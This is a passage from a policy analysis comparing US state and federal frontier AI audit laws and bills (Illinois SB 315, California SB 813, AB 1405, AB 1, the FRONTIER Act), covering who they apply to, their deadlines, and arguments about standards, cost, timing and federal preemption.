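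The bills also differ on which companies count as large. The Illinois Act uses only revenue as its test, while AB 1 would cover developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The FRONTIER Act would require both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk. A company that spends $2 billion a year developing frontier models and has $100 million in annual revenue would therefore be exempt from the Illinois audit but covered by the other two bills. If it had no revenue, only AB 1 would cover it.

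| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside examination of developers | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yearly compliance audit | Duty starts 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Law | No audit required | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | No audit required | None |
| California SB 813 | Law | Voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No audit required, but auditors must register | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
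| Virginia HB 797 | Law | Study of licensing auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly compliance audit, plus a review of adequacy for the largest developers | Expires on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
| California AB 1 | Bill, introduced 7 December 2026 | Evaluators assigned by the state | None yet |

None of the state laws passed so far requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit before 2028. Illinois also sets no deadline for finishing the first report, so the public might not see one until 2029. Legislatures may still be busy in 2027, which Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) would be "the year of the AI audit".

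### Whether the laws come too early

Supporters often compare AI audits to financial ones. Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had approved Enron's. The threat of exposure may well deter AI developers from ignoring their own frameworks. However, the risk to Andersen's reputation did not prevent Enron's fraud. Financial auditors also apply accounting standards that the audited company did not write, whereas under the Illinois law the developer writes the most important part of the audit criteria.

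Common standards could fix this, but opponents think it is too soon for states to set them. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 because California had not yet decided which uses of AI need outside verification or what an audit should examine. It also objected that applicants need no minimum experience and no independent validation of their methods. It wants California to build on international standards and rely on companies' own risk management and impact assessments. The first complaint is fair, since a designation means little if the state does not know what the auditor should be able to do. But relying on companies' own impact assessments would still leave their claims unchecked by anyone else, which is the problem audits are meant to solve.

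The California Chamber of Commerce warned at a hearing on AB 1405 that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. There are few qualified auditors, and the field will probably stay small unless developers are required to hire them, so states that wait for the profession to mature could wait indefinitely. Illinois passed its law 18 months before the audits start, which gives auditors time and a reason to prepare.

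Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of the largest developers. A basic audit would cost about 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Cost is a stronger objection to California's register, which covers auditors of many other kinds of AI and will charge them a yearly fee. The 2025 version of AB 1405 capped the fee at the agency's reasonable administrative costs, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the fee could still be high if few auditors register. If 100 auditors shared a hypothetical running cost of $2 million a year, each would pay $20,000, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a university group.

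A state label may also reassure people more than it should. SB 813 requires the agency to publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but few customers will read it. The law also makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits as a defence. People harmed by AI also have reason to worry, because a company could present a lenient audit in court, as prosecutors have cited compliance with the standard for DNA software.

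Federal law could still change these state requirements. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. One set of rules would be cheaper to follow, and developers could not play one state's requirements off against another's. Newsom and Pritzker both justified their laws partly by the lack of federal action, and Newsom called for national regulation when he signed his. The Illinois Act lets developers follow a federal law instead if the state has designated that law and it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own. But if Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits, it could abolish the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit took place.
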